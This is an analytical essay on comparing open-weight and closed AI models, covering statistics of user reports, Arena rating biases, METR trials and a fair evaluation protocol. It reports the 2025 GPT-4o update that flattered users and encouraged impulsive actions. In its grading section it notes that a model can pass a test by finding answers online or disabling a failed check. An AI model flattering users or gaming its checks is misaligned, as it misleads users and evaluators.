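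The average correlation was 0.43 with one standard method of ranking and 0.04 with another. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide to most people's preferences. They may be right, but their evidence doesn't show whether users' rankings differ because of taste or chance. The average user had submitted 59 different prompts. If each led to one vote, and the votes were spread over 20 models, each model would appear about six times. Rankings based on so few votes would differ a lot even if everyone had the same taste. Getting both 0.43 and 0.04 from the same votes is another reason for caution.

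Other studies give better evidence that tastes differ. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates how much weight Arena users give to an answer's accuracy. In one version of its model, 35% of users give accuracy almost no weight, 48% give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% give it 5.3 times the average. The last group therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of the total weight on accuracy (0.17 × 5.3 ≈ 0.9). An open-weight model that was pleasant to read but less accurate could satisfy most of these users and badly disappoint the rest.

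Readers of fiction also differ in which stories they prefer. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people chose the better of two stories, one by a reasoning model and one by its non-reasoning counterpart. In 12 of 18 comparisons, the votes varied more between readers than between pairs of stories.

The same AI system can help some people and not others. In *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (2026), 38 children wrote stories with and without the same AI system. On average the stories were better with it, but 11 of the children did worse. Some of those 11 may have done worse for reasons unrelated to the AI.

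None of these studies measured how much the gap between an open-weight and a closed model varies from user to user on real work, but the variation between tasks allows a rough estimate. On CAISI's nine tests, GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 0 to 39 points, with a standard deviation of about 16. If each user's work were an even mix of three kinds of task picked at random from a similar range, the gap would have a standard deviation of about 9 points (16 / √3) across users, not counting differences in their skill or taste.

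### Generalisability theory

Psychologists have long had a similar problem with exam marks, which depend on the questions and the examiner as well as the student. In 1963, Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced generalisability theory, a method for measuring how much each of these contributes to the variation in scores. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to language models, explains that the aim is to find out how far a score would hold under other conditions the researcher considers equally acceptable.

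The researcher first decides what to measure, such as the quality of models. Everything else that could vary, such as tasks, users and runs, is a facet. A generalisability study collects results for many combinations and splits their variance into components, one for each facet and each interaction between them. A decision study then uses those components to predict how precise a new design would be, such as one with more users and fewer tasks.

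The interaction between user and model matters more for choosing a model than the difficulty of the user's tasks, because the interaction can change how the models rank. Hard tasks on their own lower every model's score by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Repeating the same measurement doesn't reduce every component of the error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* notes that agreement between repeated runs with one prompt and one model only shows that the result holds for that prompt and model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks in which AI models judge the answers. If a judge favours a particular system, only adding more judges, not more test questions, removes that error. The same applies to user reports, where the users act as judges.

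*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models on four safety benchmarks with four kinds of surrounding software. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the variance. The generalisability coefficient, the share of the variance in models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between them, was 0.25. It would rise to only 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight kinds of software. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, and the interval around 0.25 runs from 0 to 0.88.

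*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) studied agents doing scientific work and found that the choice of model accounted for 45% of the explained variance, more than any other component. The two studies' results need not conflict, since they used different models and tasks, and the choice of model matters more when the models differ more in ability. But neither study included users as a source of variation, so neither can show how far one person's results would carry over to another.

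### More tasks or more users

Suppose closed models lead by 5 points on average, and the true gap varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is close to the rough estimate from CAISI's tests. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 31% of users are better served by the open-weight model, because a gap of zero is half a standard deviation below the average. These users would disagree with the other 69% even if everyone measured their own gap perfectly and reported it truthfully.

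The 31% depends heavily on how much users differ. It would be 16% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and 40% with a standard deviation of 20 points.

Someone who wants to know the average gap has to sample users as well as tasks. If U users each try both models on n tasks of their own, the variance of the estimated average is

τ²/U + σ²/(Un)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true gap between users, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two models from one task to the next. The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the mistake. In the example with models A and B, σ was about 57 points, because on each task the difference was 100 points one way, 100 points the other way, or zero. With τ = 10 and σ = 60:

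| Design | τ²/U | σ²/(Un) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user, 20 tasks | 100 | 180 | 16.7 points |
| 1 user, 1,000 tasks | 100 | 3.6 | 10.2 points |
| 50 users, 20 tasks each | 2 | 3.6 | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 users, 1 task each | 0.1 | 3.6 | 1.9 points |

The last three designs all use 1,000 tasks. If one user does them all, the estimate has a standard error of 10.2 points, too imprecise to detect an average gap of 5. More tasks from the same user would hardly help, because the standard error can't fall below 10. Fifty users with 20 tasks each can just about detect the gap, even though each user's report is nearly useless on its own.

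The formula assumes that the users are a random sample of the people the result is meant to cover. Fifty programmers at one company probably do similar work with similar tools, so they would count for far fewer than 50 randomly chosen users. The same is true of 50 replies on one programmers' forum.

### When one report is a good guide

A person's own gap can be far from the average, even when the average is known precisely. In the example, a reader who knew that the average was exactly 5 and used it to estimate their own gap would typically be wrong by 10 points. A single report from someone similar can give a better estimate.

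How similar the two people need to be depends on ρ, the correlation between their true gaps. It is 0 for two users picked at random and 1 for two users whose gaps always match. If a reader takes another user's measured gap as an estimate of their own, the typical error is

√(2τ²(1 − ρ) + σ²/n)

The table uses the same τ and σ as before, and a ρ of 0.9 for a similar user:

| What the reader relies on | Typical error |
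|---|---|
| A random user's 1,000 tasks | 14.3 points |
| A similar user's 20 tasks | 14.1 points |
| The exact average over all users | 10 points |
| The reader's own 100 tasks | 6.0 points |
| A similar user's 1,000 tasks | 4.9 points |

A thorough report from a similar user is the best guide in the table, and an equally thorough report from a random user is the worst. The similar user has to test thoroughly because results from only 20 tasks depend too much on chance, even when the tasks closely resemble the reader's own. Another user's thorough report is a better guide than the exact average once ρ is above about 0.5.

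Readers can judge whether another person's tasks, set-up and way of working are close to their own, even though they can't look up ρ. The developer who liked Qwen3.6 27B made this fairly easy by saying which models they used, for what purpose, and with how much supervision. Another experienced programmer who wants to read all the code has some reason to try the small model, but a company that wants an agent to work overnight doesn't. Readers can't make this comparison when someone writes only that open-weight models have caught up.

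One report can also be enough to show which model is better when the gap is very large. If closed models led by 30 points on average and τ were still 10, only about one user in 700 would be better off with the open-weight model, so almost any thorough report would correctly identify the better model.

Results can go out of date even for the person who produced them. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored their agents' programs on flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code. The larger model's lead over the smaller one fell from 0.87 to 0.44 times the standard deviation between runs.

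Readers can combine their own small trial with a published average. In the example, the best weight for a 20-task trial is τ²/(τ² + σ²/n) = 100/280, or about 36%, and the average gets the other 64%. If the trial put the open-weight model 15 points ahead and the average put the closed model 5 points ahead, the best estimate for that reader would be an open-weight lead of about 2 points. With 100 tasks, the trial would get 74% of the weight and the estimated lead would rise to about 10 points.

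## How far impressions can be trusted

The calculations so far assume that users report their results correctly. But most people judge a model from memory and feel, and they can be wrong even about whether AI saved them time.

### Developers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR that compared what developers believed about AI with how long their work took. The 16 developers had contributed to their large open-source projects for five years on average. Each listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7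 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. At that rate, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, while the developers would guess 48 minutes.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers' mistake is much clearer, because even a 2% slowdown is 22 points away from what they believed. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, so they could tell long tasks from short ones but misjudged how AI changed the time needed. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

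The developers' estimate hardly changed after weeks of experience that pointed the other way, which suggests that they partly remembered what they had expected. Work with AI may also have felt quicker because it took less effort. Some developers said it took less effort, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether this mattered.

The slowdown itself may not apply to many other people. These developers knew their code very well, and their projects had strict standards, so AI could help them less than it could help someone starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code. The tools they used are also old by now.

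The trial compared AI with no AI, not one model with another. A user who overestimates two models by the same amount will still rank them correctly. The ranking goes wrong only if the user overestimates one model more, perhaps because it needs less attention or writes more code. The trial didn't test whether that happens, but it does give good reason to doubt anyone who says a new model made them 20% faster without having timed their work.

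METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but the interval around each estimate includes zero. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by then, and that these figures underestimate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

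*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI saved developers 6% of their time overall and 12% on tasks where they had predicted a substantial saving. METR's intervals are wide, so the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the developers had some idea of where AI would help, even if they were wrong about how much.

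People's estimates also depend on what they count. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about the effect of AI on their work. Their median estimate was a 3x speed-up, but only a 1.4x to 2x increase in the value of their work, depending on the question's wording. Someone who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week may gain little if the dashboard wasn't worth a week's work. Respondents' answers to the different questions were mostly consistent, but they could all still be too optimistic.

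METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR's best guess is that they answered more realistically because they knew about the first trial, though they may have overcorrected or done different work. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could look at public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

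### Length, formatting and waiting

People also misjudge the quality of a model's answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally shows users two answers to their message for comparison, one from the model they have been using and one from another, without saying which is which.

Users preferred an answer 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Longer answers may often be better, so this preference may not all be bias. But users also preferred answers that took longer to load, which quality is less likely to explain. Scale AI guesses that people take the wait as a sign of deeper thought.

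Preferences for longer or more formatted answers can change which model looks better. When Scale AI corrected for length, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from fifth place to tenth. When it corrected for formatting instead, OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose from ninth to fifth.

Users can like an answer that is wrong. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities helped AI evaluators but made no significant difference with crowd workers. *From Lists to Emojis* found that people and automatic judges also favour lists, bold text, links and emojis. Similarly, in the 2023 imitation study, crowd workers gave high ratings to small models that had mostly learned ChatGPT's style.

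Because blind comparisons hide the models' names, they can't show how much a famous name influences people who see it. Most users see the name, and many have read a launch announcement or a ranking before they try the model. If people remember what they expected rather than what happened, as the METR developers seem to have done, the model with the better reputation has an advantage.

### From votes to ratings

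Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, runs the best-known leaderboard built from users' blind votes. It turns the votes into ratings with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that model 1 beats model 2 is

p = σ(β₁ − β₂)

where β₁ and β₂ are the models' strengths. This is the formula CAISI uses for tasks, with the opponent's strength in place of the task's difficulty. Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so a win against a strong model counts for more than a win against a weak one, and two models can get comparable ratings without ever meeting.

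Arena rates models on the same scale as chess players, so a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time, as Tunguz (2026) notes. Voters prefer the lower-rated model more than a third of the time. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. That prediction can fail if C is good at what A does badly, because the formula gives each model a single rating for all tasks.

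Tunguz, an investor, used these ratings to track the gap between open-weight and closed models. Closed models were far ahead in 2023, the two kinds were close for nearly a year after DeepSeek released R1, and closed models pulled ahead again in 2026. He adds that the ratings measure what people like in open-ended chat, not reasoning or coding.

How far impressions can be trusted depends a lot on the kind of prompt. On Scale AI's platform, only 12% of prompts were about coding and 4% tested reasoning. Most needed no more than a high school or undergraduate education. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1094 without extended thinking and 1067 with it. Claude models with thinking did better than those without it on difficult prompts, but there were too few of these prompts to affect the overall score. An overall rating can hide a gap between an open-weight and a closed model in the same way.

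Arena therefore also publishes ratings by category. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, its Expert category uses the most demanding 5.5% of prompts and separates models more sharply. Eight others cover occupational fields such as law and medicine. The legal ratings are the best starting point for a lawyer, but they still measure which answers voters preferred, and voters may not have checked whether those answers stated the law correctly.

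### Correcting for style

Arena can also estimate how much of a model's rating comes from presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add a term for style to the formula:

p = σ(β₁ − β₂ + γz)

For length, z is based on the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens therefore count as very different, and answers of 500 and 520 as nearly the same. The votes determine γ, the effect of length, together with the models' strengths. Suppose γ is 0.9 and one model's answers are always twice as long as those of an equally good rival, so that z is 1/3. The longer answers would win 57% of the votes, and without the correction that model would appear to lead by about 52 points. (The value of γ is invented.)

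When Arena introduced its correction for style in 2024, response length had by far the largest effect of the features it tested. With the correction, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially and reached third place on hard prompts, so part of the apparent gap between Llama and its closed rivals was due to style.

The correction can also remove real differences in quality. If a model's answers are longer because they show the working for a maths problem, some of the votes attributed to length were cast for quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest experiments that vary style directly. The effect of style also depends on the task. Arena found a different effect for search, and in August 2025 it made uncorrected ratings the default there again.

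In 2026, Arena began interrupting some ordinary chats with a blind comparison of two answers, and found two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. The names were hidden, so the second bias may be a preference for a familiar style. Arena now corrects for both.

Measuring what users do instead of asking them can also mislead. Arena's leaderboard for agents includes a score for how well a model responds to correction. Until September, this score counted only whether the model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit for avoiding them. Arena says the newest frontier models need correcting less often and that the old score missed this advantage.

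### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The most serious criticism of Arena is that some developers could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported this after examining two million comparisons, and found that Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but the team also tested the problem directly.

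Researchers submitted the same small model to Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the scores' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary chance. That is correct, but a developer can take advantage of chance by submitting many copies and keeping the best score. With margins of about 21 points, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. That could move the model up several places in a tight ranking, although it would raise its predicted win rate against an equal model only from 50% to 53%.

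The two sides disagree about how large the advantage is in practice. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena says they chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes come in. Arena's estimate of the gain from luck alone is more believable, since it is close to what the margins of error imply.

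Developers who submit several versions of a model can also benefit from real differences between them. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. If such a difference is real, new votes won't remove it. Arena approves of developers choosing the best version this way, because it thinks a benchmark should help them find their best model. That is a fair defence if Arena's voters want the same things as the model's eventual users. But if a version won because it was chattier, its rating would be a poor guide for a programmer. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply didn't address this kind of cherry-picking.

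Llama 4 is a clear example. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that the Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was a version Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the downloadable version. Until then, anyone using the leaderboard to judge how close open-weight models were to frontier models saw a score for a model whose weights they couldn't get.

Singh and colleagues also argue that closed developers get more data from Arena that they can use for training. They estimate that closed models received 61.4% of the data, open-weight models 29.7% and fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena objected that open models' share was 40.9%, not 8.8%. But the paper's two open groups add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

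Training on Arena data does seem to help a model win votes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on an automatic test built from Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that an AI model, not people, judged this test.

The net effect on the gap is hard to work out. More data would help closed models, but Meta tested the most private versions, and it was about to release open weights. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions privately, but marks their scores as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. This should remove most of the luck, but developers can still pick the version that voters like best.

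### Who posts, and what they post

Voters at least don't see the result before deciding whether to take part. People who post about a model do, and they are more likely to post if the result surprised them. Suppose 1,000 people try a new open-weight model and 300 of them prefer it to the closed model they were using. If 10% of those 300 post about it, but only 2% of the other 700 do, there will be 30 favourable posts and 14 unfavourable ones. More than two-thirds of the posts will favour the open-weight model, although most of the people who tried it didn't prefer it. (These numbers are invented, and the bias could just as easily go the other way.)

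Surveys have a similar problem. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for its survey replied, and they may have been unusually interested in AI, whereas METR's second trial lost the developers who were most enthusiastic about AI.

Selection also makes rare successes look common. If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time and 200 people each try it once, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them succeeds. Anyone who succeeds can post a true account with a screenshot, while the others have nothing interesting to show.

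Payment can bias what people post too. In October, Franzen reported allegations on the social network X that paid influencers were promoting Kimi K3.1 Pro. The allegations aren't enough to dismiss any particular post, and they don't affect scores from independent testers such as Artificial Analysis. If they were true, though, twenty enthusiastic posts from launch week might all have been funded by one marketing budget, and readers should count them as one source.

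### When users noticed what tests missed

Users and testers have sometimes been right when the measurements were wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's automatic tests and A/B tests had both looked good before the launch. In an A/B test, a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. A few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and launched the update.

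It now calls that decision wrong. None of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and the A/B tests were unlikely to catch it because they measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which probably made the problem worse.

This is good evidence that a few experienced people can notice something that doesn't show up in a large set of votes, but it doesn't show that their unease is usually right. The testers were mostly worried about tone and hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI also doesn't say how often testers have had doubts about an update that turned out fine.

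Later in 2025, Anthropic's users complained, correctly, that Claude's answers had got worse. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the company's infrastructure. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Another corrupted the output, and a third, in a compiler, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Because the faults affected different models and platforms at different times, the complaints didn't point to a single cause. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice the problems.

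Users could detect the decline better than they could explain it. Nobody outside Anthropic could have told a faulty compiler from a deliberate cut in quality, since both produce worse answers. Anthropic felt the need to deny that it lowers quality when demand is high (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Something similar happened the next spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes:

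- Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium.
- A bug made the model keep losing its earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour.
- A new instruction told the model to keep its messages short.

At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. The company had tested the third change for weeks without finding any harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, which is far too small for one user to tell from bad luck. Anthropic says users helped it find the faults by sending feedback or posting specific examples that others could reproduce.

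Because of these changes, someone who tried an open-weight model in Claude Code's weakest weeks could have reported that the open-weight model was catching up, when Claude Code had got worse. Someone who used the same Claude models through the API would have seen no such change, because none of the three faults affected the API.

### What a report can support

How much a report can prove depends mostly on what it claims:

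| Claim | What one user's report can support |
|---|---|
| "The model failed at this" | Proves that the failure is possible, if the report gives enough detail for others to check the output |
| "The model did this" | Proves that success is possible, if someone has checked the result, but not that it is likely |
| "I like this model better" | Good evidence about that user, especially from a blind comparison |
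| "This model makes me faster" | Weak evidence unless the user timed the work |
| "The model has got worse" | Weak evidence alone, but many independent reports are a good reason to investigate |
| "Open-weight models have caught up" | Almost no evidence beyond the user's own tasks |

If one person shows that a downloadable model can carry out a dangerous attack, that can matter a great deal to a security planner, whatever the average user's experience. But a company choosing a model for routine work needs to know how often the model succeeds, and a hundred posted successes can't show that unless someone also counts the failures.

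A good report can also lead to a better test. A few testers had sensed a problem with the GPT-4o update. After withdrawing it, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process so that it could measure the problem in later models.

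## What a fair comparison would include

In a fair comparison, the evaluator gives both models the same tasks, equally good set-ups and the same grader, and reports the results for each kind of work separately. The evaluator should settle as much as possible before seeing any scores.

| Step | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| 1. State the question and whose work it concerns | The result describes work that the reader doesn't do |
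| 2. List the kinds of work | A large gap on one kind of work disappears into an average |
| 3. Sample real tasks of each kind | The evaluator picks tasks that are well known or easy to grade |
| 4. Fix the tests, scoring and exclusions in advance | The evaluator can drop unwelcome results |
| 5. Include private tasks | A model gets credit for tasks it met in training |
| 6. Match budgets and tune each set-up with equal effort | A better set-up looks like a better model |
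| 7. Repeat the runs | One lucky run decides the result |
| 8. Grade blind | The grader's opinion of a developer affects the scores |
| 9. Compare the models on the same tasks | One model gets an easier set |
| 10. Report each kind of work, with its uncertainty, before any total | Readers with a different mix of work can't find their own answer |

Much of this is now official advice. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, introduced draft guidance in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft recommends that evaluators write down what they want to measure, give margins of error and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*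 (2026) gives similar advice on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. In August, NIST followed with a draft framework for organisations that want to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

### Choosing the tasks

The question should specify whose work is involved and what decision they face, as in "Should this insurer's claims department switch from Claude Opus 5.5 to Kimi K3.1 Pro?" That wording also helps show which tasks to collect. A general question such as "How far behind are open-weight models?" leaves out both the people and the decision.

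The evaluator also has to decide whether the result should cover only the tasks in the test or similar tasks as well. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls accuracy on the test's own tasks benchmark accuracy, and accuracy across the wider set of similar tasks generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a publisher that wants to translate one fixed catalogue, but the claims department needs generalised accuracy because next month's claims will be different. Generalised accuracy is harder to estimate, so a test can show a clear difference between two models on its own tasks but provide only weak evidence that they differ on similar ones.

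A stratum is a group of similar tasks that the evaluator samples and reports separately. The claims department's strata might be reading documents, updating records, writing to customers and investigating unusual claims. Good strata separate tasks on which the gap is likely to differ, so length and difficulty can matter as much as subject. But people are poor judges of which tasks are difficult for models. When NIST estimated how difficult GPQA-Diamond's questions were for 22 models, the estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels.

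Within each stratum, the evaluator can draw tasks at random from a log of recent work. Some strata, such as letters to customers, will be hard to grade automatically. The International Network warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. An evaluator who can't afford human graders for the letters should say that the result doesn't cover letters.

The next step is to publish a dated plan that lists the tests, the scoring rule and the reasons for excluding a task. The plan should include rules for counting refusals and runs that hit a time limit, since either can change the gap. It should also define the smallest gap that would matter to the user, because "no meaningful difference" is easy to redefine after the scores are known.

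Tasks from a company's own files are useful because developers probably haven't trained on them. If each stratum also includes public tasks of the same kind, a bigger gap between the models on the private tasks would suggest that exposure to the public ones in training had helped the open-weight model more than the closed one.

### Running and grading

The International Network recommends grading every model the same way but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. If both models got a prompt that suited one and confused the other, the difference in their scores would mostly reflect the prompt. The evaluator can keep the comparison fair by spending the same number of hours on each model or by trying the same number of set-ups.

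Evaluators don't always look for special settings for open-weight models. AISI says that it didn't in its hacking tests, and that it therefore probably underestimated these models slightly.

The tuning has to use different tasks from the final test, or the evaluator will pick a set-up that happens to suit the test. As a starting point, the Network suggests exploring with two to five tasks, then tuning on 70 to 80% of the tasks and keeping 20 to 30% for the final score. That split would be wasteful for a precise comparison, because if the final test needs 940 tasks, the evaluator would have to collect between 3,100 and 4,700 in total. The Network says the number of tuning tasks matters more than their share, so one or two hundred should usually be enough.

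A comparison can give both models the same budget in tokens, money or time, and the best choice depends on the question. Matching money makes sense for a buyer with a fixed budget, and matching time makes sense for someone with a deadline.

An easy way to check the whole procedure is to enter the same model twice under different names. The true gap is then zero, so a clear difference would mean that the margins of error are too small or that something in the set-up changed between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a test of this kind. It also cites Solomon Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Correcting them would make the margins 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide, and many reported leads would become statistical ties.

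Repeated runs are more useful on some tasks than on others. The models NIST tested averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether arguments were logically valid. They tended to get the same table problem right every time or wrong every time, while their answers to the same logic problem varied more. Extra runs would therefore help more with the logic problems, and extra questions would help more with the table problems.

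Grading should be blind, with the models' names removed and the answers shuffled before graders see them. If AI models do the grading, a sample of their grades should be checked against human judgements. Someone should also read a sample of the transcripts, because a model can pass by finding the answer online or disabling a check it failed.

### From separate gaps to a total

A user who must choose a single model for everything needs a total. The evaluator can get one by weighting each stratum by its share of the user's work:

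Δ = Σ w_s (p_open,s − p_closed,s)

Here w_s is the weight of stratum s, the weights add up to 1, and p_open,s and p_closed,s are the two models' success rates in that stratum. A positive Δ means the open-weight model is ahead.

The table applies this to four of the October scores from Artificial Analysis that Franzen lists for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5. The two sets of weights are invented, one for an office that mostly automates tasks in business software and the other for a research group.

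| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gap | Office's weight | Research group's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 73% | 70% | +3 | 60% | 10% |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 31% | 26% | +5 | 30% | 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 52% | 61% | −9 | 5% | 40% |
| CritPt (physics research) | 25% | 32% | −7 | 5% | 40% |
| Weighted gap | | | | +2.5 | −5.6 |

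For the office, the calculation is 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 − 0.05 × 9 − 0.05 × 7 = 2.5. On the same scores, the open-weight model is 2.5 points ahead for one user and 5.6 points behind for another. With equal weights, it would be 2 points behind, which describes neither user well.

Users can also work out how much their mix of work would have to change to reverse the result. Kimi leads by an average of 4 points on the first two tests and trails by an average of 8 on the other two. If the tests within each pair count equally, Kimi comes out ahead whenever the first pair makes up more than two-thirds of the total weight.

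The office's total is also less sensitive than the research group's to the choice of science tests. On the newer versions of the last two tests, HLE-Diamond and the hard subset of CritPt v2, Kimi trails by 31 and 16 points. Using those gaps would shrink Kimi's lead for the office from 2.5 points to about 1 and widen its deficit for the research group from 5.6 points to 18. The research group therefore has much more reason to consider which version is closer to its own work.

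The best source of task weights is the user's own log. Published data on what people ask AI to do is a weaker substitute. On Scale AI's chat platform, for example, 12% of prompts were about coding, but a software company's share would be far higher. Usage data also leaves out work that people have stopped giving to AI because AI did it badly.

The weights can reflect how long each task takes and how serious a mistake would be, as well as how often the task comes up. A lawyer who writes fifty emails and one contract in a week might therefore give the contract most of the weight.

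Artificial Analysis publishes separate indexes for fields such as law, engineering, and finance and accounting. Someone without a log could start with one of these, but should check which tests it includes. The finance and accounting index, for example, combines seven tests, including Humanity's Last Exam.

The uncertainty of the total depends on the weights too. If the evaluator samples each stratum separately, the variance of the estimated total is

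Var(Δ) = Σ w_s² v_s / n_s

where n_s is the number of tasks in the stratum and v_s is the variance of the difference between the models from one task to the next. For pass-or-fail tasks with one run each, v_s is roughly the share of tasks on which only one of the two models succeeds.

Suppose that share is 30% and each stratum has 100 tasks. The office's total then has a margin of error of about 7 points and the research group's about 6, so neither result would be clear. To detect the office's lead of 2.5 points reliably, the evaluator would need about 1,700 tasks in each stratum. Putting most of the tasks in the business software stratum would be more efficient, since it carries most of the office's weight.

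### How many tasks are enough

For a single stratum, the number of tasks needed to detect a gap of δ is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

where d is the share of tasks on which the models disagree. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a gap between equally good models to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With d = 0.30 and a gap of 5 points,

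n = 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.05² ≈ 940

Four strata would need almost 3,800 tasks. Halving the gap that the test should detect multiplies the number by four. Many well-known tests are much smaller, so they can reliably detect only large gaps:

| Number of tasks | Smallest gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 70 (Terminal-Bench Science) | 18 points |
| 113 (DeepSWE) | 14 points |
| 489 (CAISI's version of SWE-bench Verified) | 7 points |
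| 940 | 5 points |
| 2,600 | 3 points |

These figures assume that the models disagree on 30% of tasks, which is slightly cautious. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. At a success rate of 70%, p(1 − p) is 0.21, which reduces the number of tasks needed from 940 to about 660.

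The calculation assumes that both models get the same tasks, which reduces the error in the comparison. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this reduction "free". If each model were instead tested on its own random set of tasks, and each had a success rate of 70%, the evaluator would need about 1,320 tasks per model.

Running each task several times also helps evaluators detect smaller gaps between models. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one cut the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. In Wang's example, the 164-question HumanEval, a gap must reach 11 points to be statistically significant if the evaluator compares only the models' averages, and 8 points if the evaluator compares results question by question. Combining question-by-question comparison with many answers per question lowers the threshold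 to 2 to 4 points.

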